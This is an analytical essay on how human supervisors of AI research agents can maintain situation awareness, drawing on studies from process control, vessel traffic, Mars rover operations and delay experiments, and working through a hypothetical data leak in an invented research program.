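One experiment comes close to separating what people can remember from what they can look up. Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 36 people run a simulated water plant, 18 times each over three days. They had to move water through 23 connected tanks before a series of deadlines, with no more than five pumps on at once. Each run lasted 12 minutes and stopped twice, for two minutes, while they answered questions about the plant. During the questions, the display went blank for 17 people and stayed visible for the other 19.

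| Questions about | Correct with display hidden | Correct with display visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 33% | 43% |
| Projection | 44% | 46% |
| All levels | 39% | 57% |

The visible display helped a lot with the present state of the plant, somewhat with its meaning and hardly at all with its future. If the same holds in research, a good dashboard will remove much of the burden of remembering results and leave the supervisors nearly as puzzled as before about what the results add up to. (Whether an open-book score of this kind measures awareness at all is a separate problem.)

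Participants had only two minutes, which could explain part of this. Some comprehension questions only required finding the fullest chain of tanks, which anyone could do from the screen with enough time. A supervisor who can spend an afternoon on a question might gain much more from seeing the data than the participants did.

Time pressure explains the projection scores less well. All 18 runs used the same scenario, with the same amounts of water arriving in the same tanks at the same times, yet people didn't get better at predicting it. Gonzalez and Wimisberg suspect that practice gave people a feel for the task but no rules they could reason from. A research program doesn't offer that kind of repeated practice.

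Before the experiment, participants took a working memory test that required them to remember which way a series of rotated letters pointed while judging whether each was a mirror image. Scores predicted SA when the display was hidden but not when it was visible, and the link weakened with practice. This fits the idea that records free people from the limits of working memory. However, the direct test for a difference between the two groups wasn't significant, partly because its variables overlapped so heavily, so the result is only suggestive.

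Contrary to what the researchers expected, scores rose with practice only in the group whose display went blank. People who could always look at the display may have felt no need to use what they had learned about the plant. If so, supervisors who can look up every number with a click might be slower to build the mental model they need to interpret the numbers.

Records can also help people remember other things. The psychologists Storm and Stone found in 2015 that people who had saved one set of material remembered new material better, presumably because they no longer had to hold on to the old. This helps a supervisor with twelve lines of research to follow, but she still has to know when to reopen the file.

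### Which errors shrink and which grow?

In a study published in 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley counted SA errors in American aviation incident reports. They classed 76% of pilots' errors as failures of perception and 20% as failures of comprehension, which leaves about 4% for projection. Gonzalez and Wimisberg note that forgetting accounted for about 9% of all the errors.

The 76% describes reported incidents, though people quote it as if it described human beings in general, so it leaves out misunderstandings that never came to light. It is also much easier to establish afterwards that a pilot missed an altimeter reading than that he misjudged what it meant. Even if the figure is right for cockpits, it reflects work in which people have seconds to read an instrument and seldom get to check.

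*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's scheme for sorting these errors, which lists eight types at the levels of perception and comprehension. The mechanism gives a different prediction for each type when applied to the invented program.

| Type of error | Over weeks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data not available | Mostly shrinks | Logs hold most results, and agents can rerun an experiment |
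| Data hard to detect | Shrinks | Supervisors can plot the numbers again or collect more |
| Failure to monitor | Grows | Three people can't read 420 reports a week |
| Misperception | Shrinks | A second reader can catch a misread number |
| Memory loss | Grows | The reasons for a decision have weeks to fade |
| Missing mental model | Could go either way | People have time to learn, but the question may be new to everyone |
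| Wrong mental model | Grows | Later experiments build on it |
| Reliance on default values | Grows | A line that nobody hears about passes for a healthy one |

These are predictions rather than error counts. If they are roughly right, having more time should mainly prevent people from misreading or overlooking information in front of them, and the remaining perception errors should mostly involve reports nobody opened. Comprehension errors should make up a larger share of all errors than the 20% that Jones and Endsley found.

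The prediction about wrong mental models needs the most defence, because one would expect extra time to expose them. In 1997, Jones tested how well people recover from a wrong mental model by giving air traffic controllers false information and then cues that contradicted it. The controllers noticed only 35% of the cues.

Suppose a supervisor does as badly and has an independent 35% chance of noticing each contradictory result. The probability that she misses five in a row is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. After ten it is just over 1%. A program produces ten contradictory results soon enough, so on this reasoning a false belief shouldn't last long, and slow work would be much safer than air traffic control.

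The chances aren't independent, though. Whatever led her to dismiss the first odd result, such as a belief that line four's data are noisy, can lead her to dismiss the next nine too. If she relies on summaries, they may already leave out the oddities. Her belief also affects which results exist. Aircraft keep flying whatever their controller believes, and if the controller is wrong, they eventually get too close. But a supervisor who believes line four is hopeless tells the agents to stop running it, so it can't produce results that contradict her.

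Extra time helps if supervisors use some of it to look for evidence against what they believe. Air traffic controllers have less need to do this, because they see such evidence in the normal course of watching aircraft.

### Coming back after a week away

Most human-factors research on SA is about people who stay at their posts, but a supervisor is away from her program nearly all the time. The closest research to her case is about people who briefly leave a changing situation and have to catch up.

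In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) divide this recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, recalling one's goals and place in the task, finding what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. They consider finding the changes the neglected stage. In experiments on monitoring military airspace, participants who returned to a map after 30 or 120 seconds missed as many as 48% of the significant changes. Participants also overestimated how well they would do and underestimated how much automatic change detection would help.

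Participants in the same line of research missed 30% of significant changes even while watching continuously. A good part of the 48% therefore comes from relying on memory and a picture of the present to detect changes, rather than from having been away.

The 48% figure shouldn't be applied to research, where a supervisor can compare two dated reports instead of remembering where the dots on a map were. The reasons behind it carry over better. To find a change unaided, people have to remember the earlier state in some detail, and they remember very little of it. They also have to work out which current object corresponds to which earlier one. This is hard on the map because aircraft move, and it can be hard in a research program because agents may have split line seven into two, moved half its experiments to line nine and renamed both. A supervisor who remembers "line seven" then has to find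 out what that name refers to before she can ask about its progress.

St. John and Smallman recommend that the computer find the changes and let the user choose the order in which to review them. Their own tools, CHEX ("Change History EXplicit"), work this way, and much of the evidence they cite is their own. They report that adding pop-up alerts alone does little good. Deciding which changes are significant is harder, as they acknowledge. For aircraft, one can write simple rules about speed and heading. A rule such as "tell us whenever an agent edits code that several lines share" would have caught the scoring error on day 16, but someone would have had to think of it on day one.

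Someone who notices a change may still not know the reason for it. James Tam and Saul Greenberg, who studied people working on shared documents at different times, set out in 2006 what someone needs to know about the changes others have made: who made them, what, where, when, how and why. Software can log nearly all of this automatically, but the reason for a change goes into the record only if the person who made it writes it down. By week five, a supervisor can find out in seconds that the team dropped an idea in week two but may have no way to find out why.

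Handovers have the same weakness. When one controller relieves another, both look at the same screen, and anything the briefing left out will probably show up within minutes, perhaps while the first controller is still in the room. When a supervisor takes two weeks' leave, her program will run 840 experiments before she returns, and her stand-in may not need the missing fact until day ten. He may also not realise he needs it, because the person best placed to tell him is away.

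The first stage in St. John and Smallman's model may therefore matter more in research than in airspace monitoring, where interruptions often come without warning. Supervisors know they will stop thinking about line seven when the meeting ends, so they can use the last two minutes to write down what they expect to see next week and what would make them close the line. That record preserves their reasoning as well as the result. They can also compare the new state with it, which guards against relying on a stale memory, as with line four.

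### Does an unread record count?

If supervisors depend this heavily on records, one might say that part of their awareness is in the records. *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations* (Chiappe, Strybel and Vu, 2015) presents a moderate version of this view. It distinguishes SA that an operator stores directly from SA that she offloads, meaning that she remembers only where to find the information and can get it quickly. CHAAT's *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary from a research centre at California State University, Long Beach, describes how operators store a rough scheme of what is where rather than a detailed picture.

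This suits a supervisor well. She doesn't need to remember line seven's latest score if she knows which page shows it. "Quickly" is open to interpretation, but if it means two seconds for the controller, the same slowdown factor of 2,016 gives the supervisor 67 minutes, which is enough to find most facts in a well-kept log.

However, this view doesn't cover the scoring error, because people can use a log to answer their questions but not to find out which questions to ask. The agent's note about the error was easy to find by searching, but none of the supervisors had any reason to search, so none of them knew where to look in the sense that Chiappe and colleagues require.

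Distributed SA goes further and attributes awareness to a whole system of people and tools. Stanton and colleagues cite a 2006 definition of it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which people may hold or devices may capture. The idea draws on Edwin Hutchins's studies of cockpits. Before landing, a crew sets small markers round the airspeed dial at the speeds where the wing flaps must change. The pilots then don't have to remember the numbers and only watch the needle approach a marker. Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers its speeds.

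Stanton and colleagues apply the approach to Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected because the aircraft's systems lacked the current airspeed, and the crew didn't know why it had disconnected. An investigator who examines only what the pilots were thinking will find confusion, but tracing the information through the whole system can show where it stopped being available.

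Endsley objects that this confuses sources of SA with SA itself. Information in a display or a report isn't awareness until the person who needs it has taken it in, and objects aren't aware of anything. She also warns that, in practice, treating SA as a property of the system could make it seem enough for the needed information to be somewhere in the system, even if the person making the decision never gets it. Defenders of the systems view reply that she has misunderstood it. They study people and tools working together, because people have always used tools to think, and they don't claim that the tools themselves are aware.

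A team might have complete records that it hasn't read. On Endsley's account this team is unaware, and most people would agree. Distributed SA should lead to the same conclusion, even though every fact is somewhere in the system, because the 2006 definition requires activated knowledge and refers to its use, and nobody has activated or used what is in an unread note. Endsley's practical worry therefore applies more to a careless version of distributed SA, which counts any stored fact as awareness, than to the definition itself.

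They disagree about a different case, in which a second agent reads the note on day 17, corrects the scoring code and reruns the affected experiments, and no supervisor hears of it until Monday. Someone who studies distributed SA can say that the system noticed the error and dealt with it. Endsley's objection concerned displays and computers that only hold information, and she allowed that the matter would be different if an artifact were itself a cognisant, independent decision maker. We don't know whether an AI agent is cognisant, but unlike an airspeed dial, it reads notes and decides which experiment to run next, so her objection is weaker against agents.

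Individual awareness still matters where people have to decide. The supervisors are responsible for the program, and on Monday they may close line four based on a chart made before the correction. The agent's accurate knowledge helps them only if it reaches them before then. Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing between individual, team and system models according to the problem. Someone who wants to know how a scoring error got through the program should trace the information through agents, logs and people, but finding out whether the supervisors know enough to decide on line four requires asking them.

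## Has the model been used on slower work, and what was found?

Researchers have applied situation awareness in harbours, steelworks, crisis centres and military headquarters, where important changes take from several minutes to weeks. Stanton and colleagues also list sport and health care among its fields. These applications support the concept less than they appear to, because anyone can describe a job in terms of the three levels without checking whether people who do well on them also do the job well. Studies of vessel traffic have probably come closest to checking this. For work that lasts days or months, researchers have mostly used the model's terms without testing whether they relate to performance.

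### Ships

A vessel traffic service does for ships roughly what air traffic control does for aircraft. Its operators monitor a harbour or river, tell crews about nearby traffic and coordinate ships' movements when a conflict develops. Ships respond slowly to their controls, so the operators have to think further ahead than air traffic controllers do.

Wiersma (2010), in *Assessing Vessel Traffic Service Operator Situation Awareness*, asked whether SA helps explain how well these operators perform. His three levels of SA are similar to those for air traffic controllers. Perception covers the location, course and speed of every ship in the area. Comprehension means knowing which ships may collide or run aground, and projection means knowing where the ships will be later and what conflicts may follow.

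He first used a freeze probe in simulators in Rotterdam and Helsinki, asking operators to record where the ships were and which needed attention. The probe worked well for a single moment, but gave disappointing results when he tried to track how an operator's awareness developed over a session.

The slowness of the traffic caused this problem. In one Rotterdam situation, a possible conflict was still about eight minutes from the point of no return, which left time for more than one good approach. One operator may deal with a conflict early and another late, and both may handle it well, but a freeze between those two moments makes them look as if they differ in awareness. The operators also thought it more important to get the main ships right than to reproduce the whole picture.

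A research supervisor would have the same problem. If she deliberately leaves line nine alone until its largest run finishes in week four, she'll do badly on questions about it asked in week two, but her answers wouldn't show whether she runs the program well.

Wiersma then stopped interrupting operators and assessed what they told the ships. He and experienced trainers listed what information an operator had to pass on at each event in a scripted scenario, and what was useful but optional. Two assessors scored the operators against this list. Their scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 for most kinds of item, but only 0.65 for calls that operators made on their own initiative, which took more interpretation to score.

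He called the knowledge an operator needs at a given moment required situation awareness, or RSA. In a side study, he tried to calculate it at any time t by adding up what each event then in progress demanded:

RSA(t) = RSA of event 1 at t + RSA of event 2 at t + … + RSA of event n at t

The calculation took a great deal of work, and counting the ships showed almost as well when demands were high.

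The comparison of good and poor operators was more useful. Highly effective operators kept up with the traffic on both screens better than ineffective ones, which Wiersma took as a difference in perception. Of the items that only ineffective operators had passed on, 46% were extras. Since these operators sometimes left out essential information while supplying the extras, he concluded that they understood the situation less well. He used early and late messages as signs of how well operators were projecting.

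Wiersma's study doesn't show that SA predicts performance, because he derived both from the same messages. He treats communication as a direct measure of performance and an indirect measure of SA, and he assumes that an operator can't do anything without SA. This is close to the circular reasoning that critics of SA object to. The study does show that trainers can use the three levels of SA to describe what a poor operator gets wrong, even when the traffic moves slowly.

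van Westrenen and Praetorius (2014), in *Situation awareness and maritime traffic*, accept the circle and argue that it belongs there. In their view, SA has meaning only in relation to the user's task and the characteristics of the system. Ships take so long to respond that the operator must make long-term predictions, and for this, they say, having SA and being in control are inseparable. Lundberg's *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* describes how they adapted the extended control model to this work and gave it a prediction horizon, which takes in the operator's plans as well as the expected movements of the ships.

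They have a point about slow systems, where much of what happens next depends on orders already given. Someone who doesn't know which experiments are queued can't predict the state of line seven on Monday. But "inseparable" seems too strong, because a supervisor who reads every log while on leave may know the program thoroughly and control none of it. A definition of SA that excludes her no longer helps to distinguish people who don't know from people who can't act.

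Others have used SA to find faults in equipment. *Information engineering for supporting situation awareness of nautical traffic management operators* reports 30 deficiencies in the systems studied, 23 of them in how the interfaces support people's information processing. These findings can help designers, but the study takes the concept of SA for granted.

### Furnaces

Psychologists were studying slow processes before anyone was measuring SA. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1974 paper *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* studied operators who took only nine or ten control actions an hour. Their skill lay in moving their attention between several variables that were changing at once and combining them into a decision; manual speed made no difference. Bainbridge warned that findings about how people sample information in fast tracking tasks might not hold for industrial work with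 long response times.

The classic example is the blast furnace, whose operators the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc studied in the 1980s. He examined how they judged what was going on inside the furnace from indirect signs, and how they anticipated changes in a process that responds so late. He didn't score them on Endsley's levels because she hadn't yet published her full model.

*A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2026) describes how slowly a blast furnace responds to its operators. A furnace is about 40 metres high and makes around 10,000 tons of iron a day, and nobody can measure its internal state directly. If the iron is too cool, operators can inject more powdered coal near the bottom, but the temperature doesn't respond for about three hours. They can also add extra coke at the top, but it must first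 sink through the furnace, which takes six to eight hours. If the iron solidifies inside, recovery takes more than a month.

Their display predicts up to 40 hours ahead and lets operators try out an action before they take it. It calculates the outcome by adding the effects of each action to what would have happened anyway:

y(t + k) = y₀(t + k) + Σ Sᵢ(k − s) × Δmᵢ(s)

Here y is a result, such as the iron's temperature, k half-hour steps from now, and y₀ is what it would be if the operator did nothing. Δmᵢ(s) is the change to control i at step s, and Sᵢ(k − s) is the effect of one unit of that change after k − s steps. The sum runs over all controls and all steps up to k.

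In the paper's example, the iron is 15 degrees too hot and production is slightly low. The operator tests changes on a predictive display before making any to the furnace. He first tries cutting coke by 20 kilograms per ton of iron, and the predicted temperature falls far below target. He then adds more coal to the plan, timed for eight hours from now because the cut in coke won't have any effect for about six. That corrects the predicted temperature but leaves production too low, so he also plans a stronger blast of air. With all three changes, predicted temperature and production meet their targets.

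Hashimoto and colleagues designed the display partly to maintain SA, which they describe as understanding how the operator's controls affect the results through the flow of material and energy. This description mostly covers comprehension and projection. They plan to test the display with people in a simulator but have so far shown only that its calculations work. The design is promising but provides no evidence yet about SA in slow work.

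### Crisis staffs and headquarters

In a 1998 study, the Swedish researchers Henrik Artman and Christer Garbis described emergency staffs who worked on a different timescale from the front line. A crew at a burning building may be thinking about the next ten minutes while the staff consider who will relieve the crew that night. We can't tell from that difference whether either group had good situation awareness, or whether having it improved their decisions.

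The elements are also less concrete in this work. In a 2011 study of crisis response that Lundberg cites, the things worth sharing included goals, functions, resources, reinforcements and capacity. Someone has to judge how much capacity is left, much as a research supervisor has to judge how promising a line of inquiry still is.

Endsley herself has applied the model to slow military work. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, discuss the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition could produce a new air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions, every 72 hours, when the usual cycle took weeks. The forces needed to know, among other things, the disposition, actions and intentions of both sides, as well as the terrain and conditions. The command centre was equipped for more than 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages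 a day, so knowing all this took far more than access to the data.

Endsley and Jones count the faster cycle as a key reason for the coalition's victory in the Gulf War. They may well be right, and the war illustrates their argument, but it can't really test it, because the coalition also destroyed much of Iraq's communications and nobody measured what individual commanders on either side knew.

Better evidence comes from studies of planning. *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (National Research Council, 1998) reviews a group of them from 1989 to 1994 on what it calls low-tempo tactical planning, where commanders have time to reflect. The studies found that biased decisions and poor situation awareness contributed to poor plans. Experts differed from novices in their awareness of uncertain assumptions and of what the enemy was doing. They were also better at focusing on important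 factors, and they sought evidence both for and against their beliefs.

This finding seems the most relevant to research of all those from slower work, though it fits the three levels only partly. Knowing what the enemy is doing is ordinary SA. Looking for contrary evidence is an activity, so it belongs to the process of situation assessment, and awareness of an uncertain assumption is knowledge about one's own beliefs as much as about the situation. When people have time to think, good and poor planners apparently differ largely in how they treat their own picture of events. For example, a supervisor may know the latest score on every line but have forgotten that all twelve scores depend on one untested piece of code.

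In a later military model, proposed by David Bryant in 2006, the plan is part of situation awareness. As Lundberg describes it, a commander has a conceptual model of how the operation should unfold and indicators to monitor as it does. The commander compares the situation with this model instead of only projecting the present forwards. This suits research rather well, since supervisors who note at the end of a meeting what would make them close a line of work already have such an indicator.

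### Steering a rover once a day

The closest precedent is Mars rover exploration, in which scientists pursue open questions through a machine they can't watch. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004 for missions of about 90 Martian days, but Spirit worked until 2010 and Opportunity until 2018.

A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the rovers could exchange data with Earth only at certain times, so the team directed them in daily cycles. A rover sent its pictures and measurements in the Martian afternoon. During the Martian night, engineers checked its condition while scientists discussed the new data and agreed on what to do next. The engineers then turned this plan into commands, which reached the rover in the morning. The rover carried them out alone during the day.

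A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than one on Earth, so at first the team started work 40 minutes later each day. After it returned to ordinary hours, it sometimes had to make the next day's plan before it knew how the last one had turned out.

The three levels fit this work easily enough. Perception would include the rover's position, its available power and the observations received so far. Projection would include whether it can reach a sunny slope before winter. Comprehension is harder to apply because it covers two different things. An engineer may need to understand why a motor is drawing too much current, a question that usually has a definite answer. A geologist wants to know whether a layer of rock formed in standing water, and specialists can argue about that for years after the rover has moved on.

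An accident in 2005 shows what can happen between two reports. On 26 April, the rover Opportunity had covered about 40 metres of a long drive when it ran into a ripple of soft sand. Its wheels kept turning, far enough to have taken it another 50 metres, and dug themselves in. The team found out when the data arrived, and freeing the rover took more than five weeks. Nobody on Earth could have prevented this by paying closer attention that day. Afterwards, the engineers made more use of the rover's own cameras to check whether it was moving and to stop it if it wasn't. A research program that meets weekly can handle abrupt changes between meetings the same way, with an automatic check where the work is done.

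Spirit's best-known discovery also came from a fault. One of its front wheels stopped turning in 2006, so the rover drove backwards and dragged the wheel through the soil. In 2007 the trench exposed bright material that was about 90% silica, which pointed to past hot springs or steam vents. The scientists could hardly have projected this find, but they recognised what it meant and changed their plans within a few cycles.

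Researchers who studied the rover teams described how they worked but did not score their SA. The sociologist Janet Vertesi's 2015 ethnography of the mission describes how scientists processed the same picture in several ways to bring out different features, and how the team aimed for consensus before it sent a plan. In 2012, Joel Chan, Susannah Paletz and Christian Schunn analysed recordings of the scientists' conversations and found that expressions of uncertainty rose before somebody drew an analogy, then returned to their usual level. If these are examples of comprehension in a science program, much of it takes place in conversation, and a test that questions people one at a time will miss part of it.

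The rover missions therefore show that people can direct research for years through delayed reports from a machine, but not that the three-level model explains how. The staffing was also the reverse of what AI supervisors can expect. Dozens of scientists and engineers planned and interpreted each rover's day, whereas the invented program has three people for 60 experiments.

### Projects and epidemics

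In projects that last months, "awareness" often means knowing what colleagues are doing. In 2004, Carl Gutwin, Reagan Penner and Kevin Schneider studied open-source software projects whose developers lived far apart. The developers kept a general idea of who was working on what, largely by reading mailing lists and chat, and found out details when they needed them. A supervisor with twelve lines of inquiry might do something similar, but the study didn't divide awareness into levels or test whether better-informed developers wrote better software.

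Public health officials use "situational awareness" to mean timely data about disease. A 2006 US law called for a national network to provide such data in near real time. Such a network can supply the data even if no official understands them, so the term here doesn't refer to a person's awareness, which is what Endsley defined. Cyber defence also has a large literature on "situational awareness", much of it about tools for collecting and displaying data.

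### What people do when effects come late

Few field tests exist, but this matters less because psychologists have studied delay directly in the laboratory. Although they seldom measured situation awareness, they controlled what people could see and how long their decisions took to have an effect.

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, asked people to keep a refrigerated storeroom at 4°C by hand after its thermostat had failed. The temperature responded to the dial only after a delay. Many participants turned the dial, saw too little happen and turned it further, then had to reverse when the room overshot. Some came to believe that particular numbers on the dial were good or bad. They could all read the temperature, but they lacked a mental model that included the delay, so more accurate perception wouldn't have helped them.

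In Swedish experiments that Berndt Brehmer and Robert Allard published in 1991, participants acted as fire chiefs who sent units to fight simulated forest fires. Those who received their units' reports late did much worse, and practice helped them little. They could have let the units fight fires on their own initiative, which makes sense when the units see the fire before the chief does, but they delegated no more than other participants. People who supervise AI agents have already delegated most fast decisions, so they avoid this mistake. But they still decide how to divide the agents between lines of inquiry, and they see the effects of those decisions late.

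The management researcher John Sterman published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1989, using a beer distribution game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills orders from stock and orders more from the next player up the chain. An order takes two weeks to arrive, and the beer takes at least two more to come back. Customers buy four cases a week until week five, then eight a week for the rest of the game.

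Orders rose far above demand and then collapsed, although a steady adjustment would have been enough. The teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a good ordering rule. Afterwards, many players blamed the swings on rising and falling customer demand, but their own ordering had caused them.

Sterman explained the orders with a simple rule:

order = expected demand + α × (desired stock − stock − β × beer on the way)

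α measures how strongly a player reacts to a shortage, and β measures how much of the beer already ordered the player takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average β was about 0.34, so players acted as if about two thirds of the beer they had ordered would never arrive.

Suppose line seven looks weak on Monday and the supervisors assign it 40 extra experiments. A week later, the results haven't come in and the line still looks weak. If the supervisors behave like Sterman's players, they count the 40 as about 14. The line still seems about 26 short, so they order more, and may do so again the week after. By the time the first results arrive, they may have moved machines from three other lines to line seven. The pending experiments are part of the present situation and anyone could have looked them up, so in Endsley's terms the supervisors' SA was poor. But Sterman's model, unlike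 hers, predicts that people will undercount pending work in particular.

People also have trouble with simple accumulation. Sterman later gave graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. More than nine in ten could tell when the most people entered, but fewer than half could tell when the most people were inside, which is the moment when departures begin to exceed arrivals. The same mistake would be easy to make with unread reports. Suppose 420 reports arrive every week, and the three supervisors read 100 in the first week and increase that number by 50 each week, reaching 350 in the sixth. The pile grows every week and reaches 1,170 after six weeks, though the supervisors may feel that they're catching up because they are reading more each week.

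These games squeeze months into an hour or two, whereas a real supervisor has time to write down what she has ordered and when she expects to see the effect. Doing so would probably prevent many of the mistakes players make in the beer game, and a list of pending decisions is probably more useful to her than another chart of results. But the players had the advantages of a single task, short and regular delays, and nothing else happening while they waited. If a change she makes on day eight shows its effect on day 29, another 1,260 experiments will have finished and the team will have met three times, probably changing other things each time. Even if she remembers her decision, she won't easily tell which change caused the improvement.

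More information about outcomes may not solve this. In 1993, Kishore Sengupta and Tarek Abdel-Hamid had students manage a simulated software project. Students who were told how the project's variables were related made better decisions than those who were shown only how their earlier decisions had turned out. This agrees with the water plant experiment, in which a visible display did little to improve projection.

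### What research shares with these cases

Furnace operators, rover scientists and research supervisors all depend on indirect reports, and their work continues while they wait to see the effects of their decisions. Habits that help in one of these jobs, such as setting alarms for abrupt changes and tracking actions that haven't taken effect yet, ought to help in the others.

Most of these cases also involve a process that somebody understands. Hashimoto and colleagues can predict the furnace's temperature because earlier work gave them the response S for each control. Nobody knows S for line seven. Twenty more experiments might settle its question or show that the question made no sense, and there are no similar earlier cases from which to estimate the odds. Sterman could show that his players had done badly only because he could calculate what good play would have cost. Nobody can do that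 calculation for a research program, so a supervisor who misjudges a delay may never find out.

The goals are usually fixed as well. The target temperature of the iron doesn't change because of what the operators learn during the shift. In research, a result in week four can persuade the supervisors that they have been asking the wrong question, and then different facts become relevant. Military planners share the uncertainty about the process, since an enemy tries to be unpredictable, but they normally know what they are trying to achieve. The rover scientists' work is closest to research in both its uncertainty and its changing goals, though their engineers knew in detail how the rover worked.

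Lundberg cites an early SA model in which people can perform well with little SA when uncertainty is low, but need more as uncertainty rises. By that reasoning, research supervisors need more SA than furnace operators do. But they also have less information for deciding what they should be aware of. Wiersma's trainers, by contrast, could list everything a harbour operator needed to know because they had helped to write the scenario.

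## What would it mean to perceive and comprehend a research program, and do supervisors manage it?

Nobody has written a list for research like the one Wiersma's trainers wrote for a harbour. Even a rough list for the invented program and its 2,520 experiments would help show what supervisors are likely to miss and whether anyone could tell they had missed it.

### What is there to know?

At the level of perception, a supervisor would need to know which experiments ran, which failed and roughly what the rest scored. She would also need to know which experiments the agents planned and then dropped, and where they departed from the plan. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, suggest that she would need to track the agents themselves, too. A model update or a change in instructions can make the same agent behave differently from one session to the next, sometimes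 without its users realising. If this happens in week three, the supervisor needs to know which experiments came before the change.

Dropped experiments are easy to overlook because they leave no results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned to evaluate three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration. It quickly tested one, saw some positive results and dropped the other two, so its exploration ended after five hours. Someone who reads only the results would learn how one method performed and might assume it had beaten the others.

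To comprehend the program, the supervisor has to know which hypothesis each result bears on, what the team has ruled out and which results share a flaw. (The program's question is why a training method that works on small models fails on large ones.)

| What a supervisor perceives | What it means for the program |
|---|---|
| Nine runs on line two crashed, all with the largest models | Line two's good scores come from small models, so they don't yet bear on the question |
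| An agent skipped the slowest training speed to save time | Large models may simply need slower training, and nobody has ruled this out |
| Lines two and eight started from the same trained model | A fault in that model would affect both lines, so their agreement proves little |
| Four runs on line five showed no effect | Four runs are too few to count against the idea |

Anyone with a good log can look up the items in the left column. The items in the right column also require a mental model of how such experiments work, and someone has to combine facts that may come from different agents and have been logged weeks apart.

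The supervisor doesn't need all 2,520 scores, but the facts she does need can change as the work proceeds. A crash on line two is trivial until somebody asks whether large models crash more often than small ones. Then she needs to know about every crash since the first day.

### A leak on line three

Suppose line three tests whether the method fails on large models because their training data repeats itself too much. On day 9, an agent replaces some of the repeated passages with fresh ones from an archive. The team built its test of 1,000 questions from the same archive in week one, and 300 of those questions end up in the training data along with their answers. Researchers call this a data leak. The models now score points for remembering answers they have already seen. (The scoring code works properly in this version of the story.)

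Before the change, the largest model answered 400 of the 1,000 questions correctly. It now gets 270 of the 300 leaked questions right and 280 of the other 700, which is still 40%. Its total is 550, so its score rises from 40% to 55% although it is no better at the task. Large models tend to memorise more readily than small ones, so the leak helps them most, and the supervisors are hoping to see large models improve.

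On day 15, the agents report in their summary that they refreshed the training data and that the score rose by 15 points. Both statements are true. The supervisors are delighted, because nobody expected line three to succeed before week five. They increase line eleven, which builds on line three's models, from five experiments a day to ten. They close line six, which was testing a rival explanation, to free machines for the extra experiments.

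This could be a failure of perception if no supervisor opened the log entry that names the archive. A supervisor who did read it would still have to recall that the test came from the same archive and see what follows from that. If she didn't, she would have every fact she needed but fail at comprehension, like a controller who knows the heights of both aircraft but overlooks the clearance.

Comprehension can also lead to perception. An experienced supervisor may distrust a 15-point jump that comes two weeks early, and search the log for a cause. Endsley has said that people needn't go through the levels in order. In research, they may often start with a suspicion about what a result means and then look for the facts.

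If the supervisors find the leak on day 29, line three has already run 100 experiments on the leaked data, and line eleven has run 140 that started from line three's models. A good log can produce a list of all 240 in seconds, but the list won't include the 70 experiments that line six would have run in those two weeks. To repair the program, the supervisors have to know which of their own decisions relied on the false result, and the agents' logs may not contain those decisions.

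They could also overreact and conclude that the idea behind line three is wrong. The leak only removes the evidence for the idea, which leaves it about as plausible as it was on day 8.

### Does comprehension have a right answer?

A controller can check her picture against the radar at once, and within five minutes she will see from the aircraft whether she was right. The supervisors can check the leak almost as easily, by comparing the archive with the test. But they may argue for months about the 700 questions that didn't leak, even though they agree on everything the agents did. One supervisor takes the unchanged 40% to mean that repetition was never the problem. Another replies that the agent replaced only a tenth of the repeated passages, which may have been too few to make a difference.

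Experts disagree even about finished work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun. Reviewers judge a paper's quality, which isn't quite the same as judging what its results mean. Still, a test of supervisors' comprehension that used one expert's opinion as the answer key would probably mark other experts wrong.

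Agents may make a research program harder for supervisors to comprehend. Lou and colleagues point out that people often judge an agent's output by whether it is useful or suits the context, and that such judgments are open to dispute. A fluent explanation can also hide how little evidence supports it. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

Much of comprehending a research program has a right answer, because it concerns what the team varied, what it held constant and what it never tried. If it didn't, "she doesn't understand her program" would mean little more than "I disagree with her". On day 9, for example, the agent changed both the amount of repetition and the presence of test answers, so nobody can tell from a rise in the total score which one mattered, whatever they think about repetition. Nobody has yet trained a large model on data with all the repetition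 removed and no leaked questions, so a supervisor who thinks the team has run that experiment is mistaken.

Some long disputes about what a result means turn out to depend on a simple fact. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, seemed to reach a detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Physicists debated for months what this could mean. Early in 2012, the team found that a badly connected fibre-optic cable had distorted the timing, a fault that checking the cable would have revealed at any time during the debate.

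The weak point in this reply is "what it never tried", because that list is endless and most of it is irrelevant. Someone has to decide which omissions matter, and experts differ on that kind of judgment. It helps to count only the alternatives that the team has named or that a competent reviewer would raise.

Kirgis and colleagues offer some evidence that reviewers agree more about what the flaws are than about how much they matter. In their study, human experts and AI reviewers independently criticised research papers written by agents. One expert called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. The AI reviewer of the same paper had already pointed out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish this. But the AI reviewers listed such fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. A supervisor may likewise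 be able to list every flaw in her program and still not comprehend it, because comprehension includes knowing how much each fact matters for her goals.

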